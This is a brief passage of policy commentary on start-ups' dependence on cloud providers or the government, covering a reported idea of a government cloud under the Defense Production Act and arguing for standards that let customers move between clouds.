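The levers look different to someone who fears the government more than the cloud companies. Corrigan reports a suggestion that Washington could create a public cloud under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. A start-up that moved to that cloud to escape Amazon's terms would depend on the government instead. Standards that let customers move between clouds would reduce both kinds of dependence, as long as neither the government nor one company controlled who could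 connect.
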